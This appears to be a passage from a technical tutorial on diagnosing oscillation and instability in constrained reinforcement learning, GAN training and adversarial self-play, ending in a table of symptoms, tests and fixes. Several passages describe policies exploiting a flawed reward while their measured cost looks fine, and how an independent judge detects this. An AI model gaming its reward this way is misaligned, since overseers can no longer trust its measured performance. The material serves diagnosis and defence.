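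Too few runs can also mislead. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports two tasks on which three runs happened to agree, giving a tight estimate that the next 17 runs contradicted.

Averages over the end of training have the same weakness. On a button-pressing task with a cost limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues measured an average cost of 24.85 under PI control in the last 5% of training. The standard deviation across ten runs was 8.39, so about half of such runs would exceed the limit if the costs followed a bell curve.

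The interval between evaluations can also hide a cycle or make it look slower. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) notes that evaluation frequency doesn't bias most of its stability measures as long as performance isn't cyclical. If cost completes a swing every 50 updates and the trainer measures it every 50 updates, the chart is flat. Measuring every 48 updates produces a false swing that lasts 1,200 updates.

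A falling loss is weak evidence of progress when the opponent is also changing. In the game xy, if the two players circle the solution at a distance of 1, the policy's loss moves between −0.5 and 0.5. It falls during half of every lap, but the pair never gets closer to the solution. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a policy that plays against itself in a symmetric zero-sum game. The policy's return stays at zero even while its strategy rotates steadily, so a chart of the return looks the same as it would if the policy had converged.

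### Testing a penalty weight

When cost and the multiplier λ both swing, an engineer can measure the lag between them by shifting one curve until it best matches the other. If a full swing takes 80 updates and λ trails cost by about 20, λ has the quarter-cycle lag of integral control. However, this doesn't show that λ causes the swings, because λ would trail any regular wave in cost by a quarter cycle, including one caused by a robot's arena alternating between easy and hard layouts.

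Changing the enforcer's step size, K_I, gives better evidence of the cause. In the spring model, the time per swing is proportional to 1/√K_I, so quadrupling K_I should halve it. Swings also got shorter at higher K_I in Stooke and colleagues' runs on the Doggo robot. If alternating arenas caused the swings, changing K_I would not affect the time per swing.

The most direct test is to hold λ at its recent average and continue training the policy. If the swings stop, the loop between policy and penalty was sustaining them. In the spring model, with a reward curvature of 0.2 and λ fixed at 0.8, cost moves to the limit of 1 without swinging.

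In this test, cost may settle away from the limit. Fixing λ at 0.7 instead of 0.8 raises the cost at which the run settles from 1 to 1.5. Spoor and colleagues saw a larger gap on a task where a robot circles inside a boundary. They chose a fixed λ to give a cost of about 25, but the average cost was 4.75.

Freezing the penalty is also a poor permanent fix. When Spoor and colleagues set a cost limit of 400 for a simulated hopping robot, the standard deviation of cost across runs was 199 with λ frozen and 35 with the dual update adjusting it.

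To measure sampling noise, the engineer freezes the policy and measures its cost repeatedly. If the cost readings have a standard deviation of 30 during training but 10 for the frozen policy, sampling noise accounts for about a ninth of the variance during training. Chan and colleagues likewise separate variation between trials of a fixed policy from variation during training and between runs.

Both freezing tests give the same results for a limit cycle as for a weakly damped loop whose swings are sustained by noise. One way to tell them apart is to use four times as many episodes per reading. This halves the noise, which should roughly halve the swings that noise sustains but leave a limit cycle about the same size. In the small GAN that Grimmer and colleagues trained on photographs, changing the number of samples per step made the paths more or less noisy but didn't change their general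 pattern.

A running total of excess cost shows whether a run is still breaking its limit. Müller and colleagues suggest that practitioners may let good and bad episodes cancel when adding up reward but not when adding up violations. Noise then inflates the total, because readings below the limit don't offset those above it. If a policy's true cost is exactly at the limit and the readings have a standard deviation of 10, the total grows by about 4 per reading. In the two-seed example it grows by 20 per reading, which is too much to be caused by noise of that size alone.

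Some stability scores barely register slow cycles. Chan and colleagues measure variation over time from the changes between successive readings, so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. If reward swings smoothly between 50 above and 50 below its average every 100 readings, it changes by at most about 3 between readings. Their drawdown measure, which uses the fall from the best result so far, would register the full drop of 100.

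### Training a fresh opponent

A discriminator or attacker has too many settings to plot, and its success depends on the policy it faces. A trainer can instead freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it, which estimates how much weakness remains. The duality gap, which is zero at a saddle point, does this for both sides:

gap = (highest f the enforcer can reach against this policy) − (lowest f the policy can reach against this enforcer)

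In the game f(x, y) = xy, with x and y limited to the range from −1 to 1, the gap equals |x| + |y|. If (x, y) circles the origin at a distance of 0.5, f passes through zero four times per lap, but the gap stays between 0.5 and 0.71.

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, estimate the gap by copying each network and training the copy against the frozen original of the other. They use separate data for training the GAN, training the copies and measuring the gap. In tests on simple artificial data, the gap fell to zero in runs that converged, and became large or swung widely in unstable ones. When a generator of handwritten digits settled on a single digit, the gap was flat but above zero. A trainer therefore needs to check both the level of the gap and its trend.

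On CIFAR-10 photographs, the gap ranked four types of GAN in the same order as FID. The absolute correlation between the gap and FID was 0.87 to 0.94 for the three types with a regularised discriminator, but only 0.32 for the unregularised type. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the unregularised discriminator was getting worse while the generator improved. They recommend using the first term of the gap to judge the generator alone. That term correlated strongly with FID for all four types.

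The estimate can also be wrongly close to zero. Each copy starts from the current network's weights, so if the slope there is zero, the copy never moves, even when a better reply exists nearby. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) fix this in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* by adding a little random noise to the copy's starting weights. In the earlier example f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, with y = 0, a policy copy that starts at exactly x = 0 stays there, but one that starts at x = 0.1 moves away and lowers f. Sidheekh and colleagues report that their version distinguishes convergence from mode collapse and divergence better than the original estimate.

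An opponent can prove that a weakness exists by exploiting it, but its failure to do so is only weak evidence of safety, because even a thorough search can miss a weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) trained new attackers against defended Go programs. One attacker improved steadily and then stalled late in training, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had reached its limit or was about to improve suddenly, as an earlier attacker had.

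### Looking for rotation in real GANs

The path-angle test checks for circling near the point where training stopped. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) draw a straight line from the networks' initial weights to their best weights and a little beyond. At points along the line, they compute the cosine of the angle between the line and the direction given by both networks' gradients.

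If the solution only attracts the pair, the cosine is 1 before the solution and −1 after it. If the pair only circles the solution, it moves at right angles to the line and the cosine is near 0. The cosine then has a bump close to the end, because the line passes slightly to one side of the true centre and briefly runs along the circles. When attraction and circling combine, the plot shows both the change of sign and the bump.

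Berard and colleagues tested two GAN losses on a simple artificial dataset, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and found the bump in every case. The Jacobian's eigenvalues also had large imaginary parts, which confirms rotation. Most of the end points were stable, so this is evidence of damped circling near a resting point, not of a limit cycle.

The generator's end point was never a minimum of its own loss, although the images were good. The generator could have lowered its loss by changing its parameters while the discriminator stayed fixed, so the true duality gap there was above zero. A positive gap therefore doesn't always mean that the generator is poor. Berard and colleagues question whether good image generation requires an equilibrium.

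### Five causes that look alike

A limit cycle and sampling noise both make cost move up and down around its limit. Freezing the policy distinguishes them because it removes the cycle but leaves the noise. A plot of cost against λ can also help, since a limit cycle traces the same loop repeatedly, a damped run spirals inwards, and noise leaves a cloud. In *Controlled-Minimax* (2026), ordinary training on the Dirac-GAN stays on a loop, while a method from control theory spirals inwards.

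When no policy can meet the cost limit, the multiplier λ keeps rising and cost levels off above the limit. A slow multiplier looks similar early on, but cost is still falling. To tell the two apart, the engineer can train a policy to minimise cost and ignore reward. If even this policy exceeds the limit, a higher λ is unlikely to help. The test isn't conclusive, because the learning algorithm may have missed a safer policy.

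Reward exploitation can occur while cost and KL divergence stay on target, so a judge not used in training should score policies saved throughout the run. If its scores fall while the training reward rises, the policy is probably exploiting the reward. Freezing the enforcer doesn't stop this if the reward is flawed. After a KL overshoot, by contrast, quality may recover as β rises to correct it.

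Cross-play between saved versions can show whether the attacker and defender are making progress or cycling. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* recommends alpha-rank for the same purpose, which ranks saved policies by how often a population would use them if its members kept switching to strategies that beat the current ones. The latest policies rank highest if training is progressing, while several old and new policies share the top ranks if it is cycling.

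Cross-play should include ordinary conditions as well as attacks. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tested saved controllers both with accurate sensor readings and against saved adversaries that falsified them. After the eighth round, one training method produced controllers that no longer worked properly with accurate readings. Another method reached a plateau on which the adversary dominated, so a flat curve doesn't show that the defender has become robust.

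*Seirênes* (2026) extended a language-model self-play run to about three times its usual length. One role gave misleading hints, and another solved problems with or without them. The hints lowered the solver's reward throughout the longer run, and the updates remained numerically stable. This rules out an adversary that has stopped working, but the run could still have been cycling among kinds of hint.

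### Choosing the first fix

In the table, "experiments" means researchers tested the entry in training runs, though not always on large models. "Theory" means the entry follows from a mathematical model, and "inference" means it is a reasonable conclusion that hasn't been tested directly.

| Symptom | Confirming test | First fix | Main risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and λ swing together | Swings stop when λ is fixed | Proportional control | Noise reaches the penalty | Test: theory. Fix: experiments, with mixed results |
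| Cost fluctuates with no steady period | A frozen policy's readings vary as much | More episodes per reading | More computation, or later readings | Theory |
| λ keeps rising and cost levels off above the limit | Training on cost alone also ends above the limit | A looser limit or a changed task | More unsafe behaviour | Theory |
| λ stays high after large early violations, and the policy is overcautious | Reward recovers when λ restarts lower, and cost stays within the limit | Pausing accumulation during large violations | A slower response to real danger | Test: inference. Fix: experiments |
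| KL passes its target and then falls back | The overshoot disappears when β is fixed at its later value | A lower controller gain | β adjusts too slowly in a short run | Theory |
| A GAN keeps switching between kinds of sample | The duality gap is large or swings | Zero-centred penalties on real and generated samples | More computation | Experiments |
| Reward rises while quality falls | A judge kept out of training gives falling scores | A corrected reward, or a cap on the exploited score | The policy finds another flaw | Inference |
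| Attack success swings and old attacks work again | Later defenders lose to early attackers in cross-play | Replaying old attacks | Less training on new attacks | Inference |
| Attack success swings but both sides improve | Later versions do better against all earlier opponents | No change | A cycle longer than the test | Test: experiments. Advice: inference |
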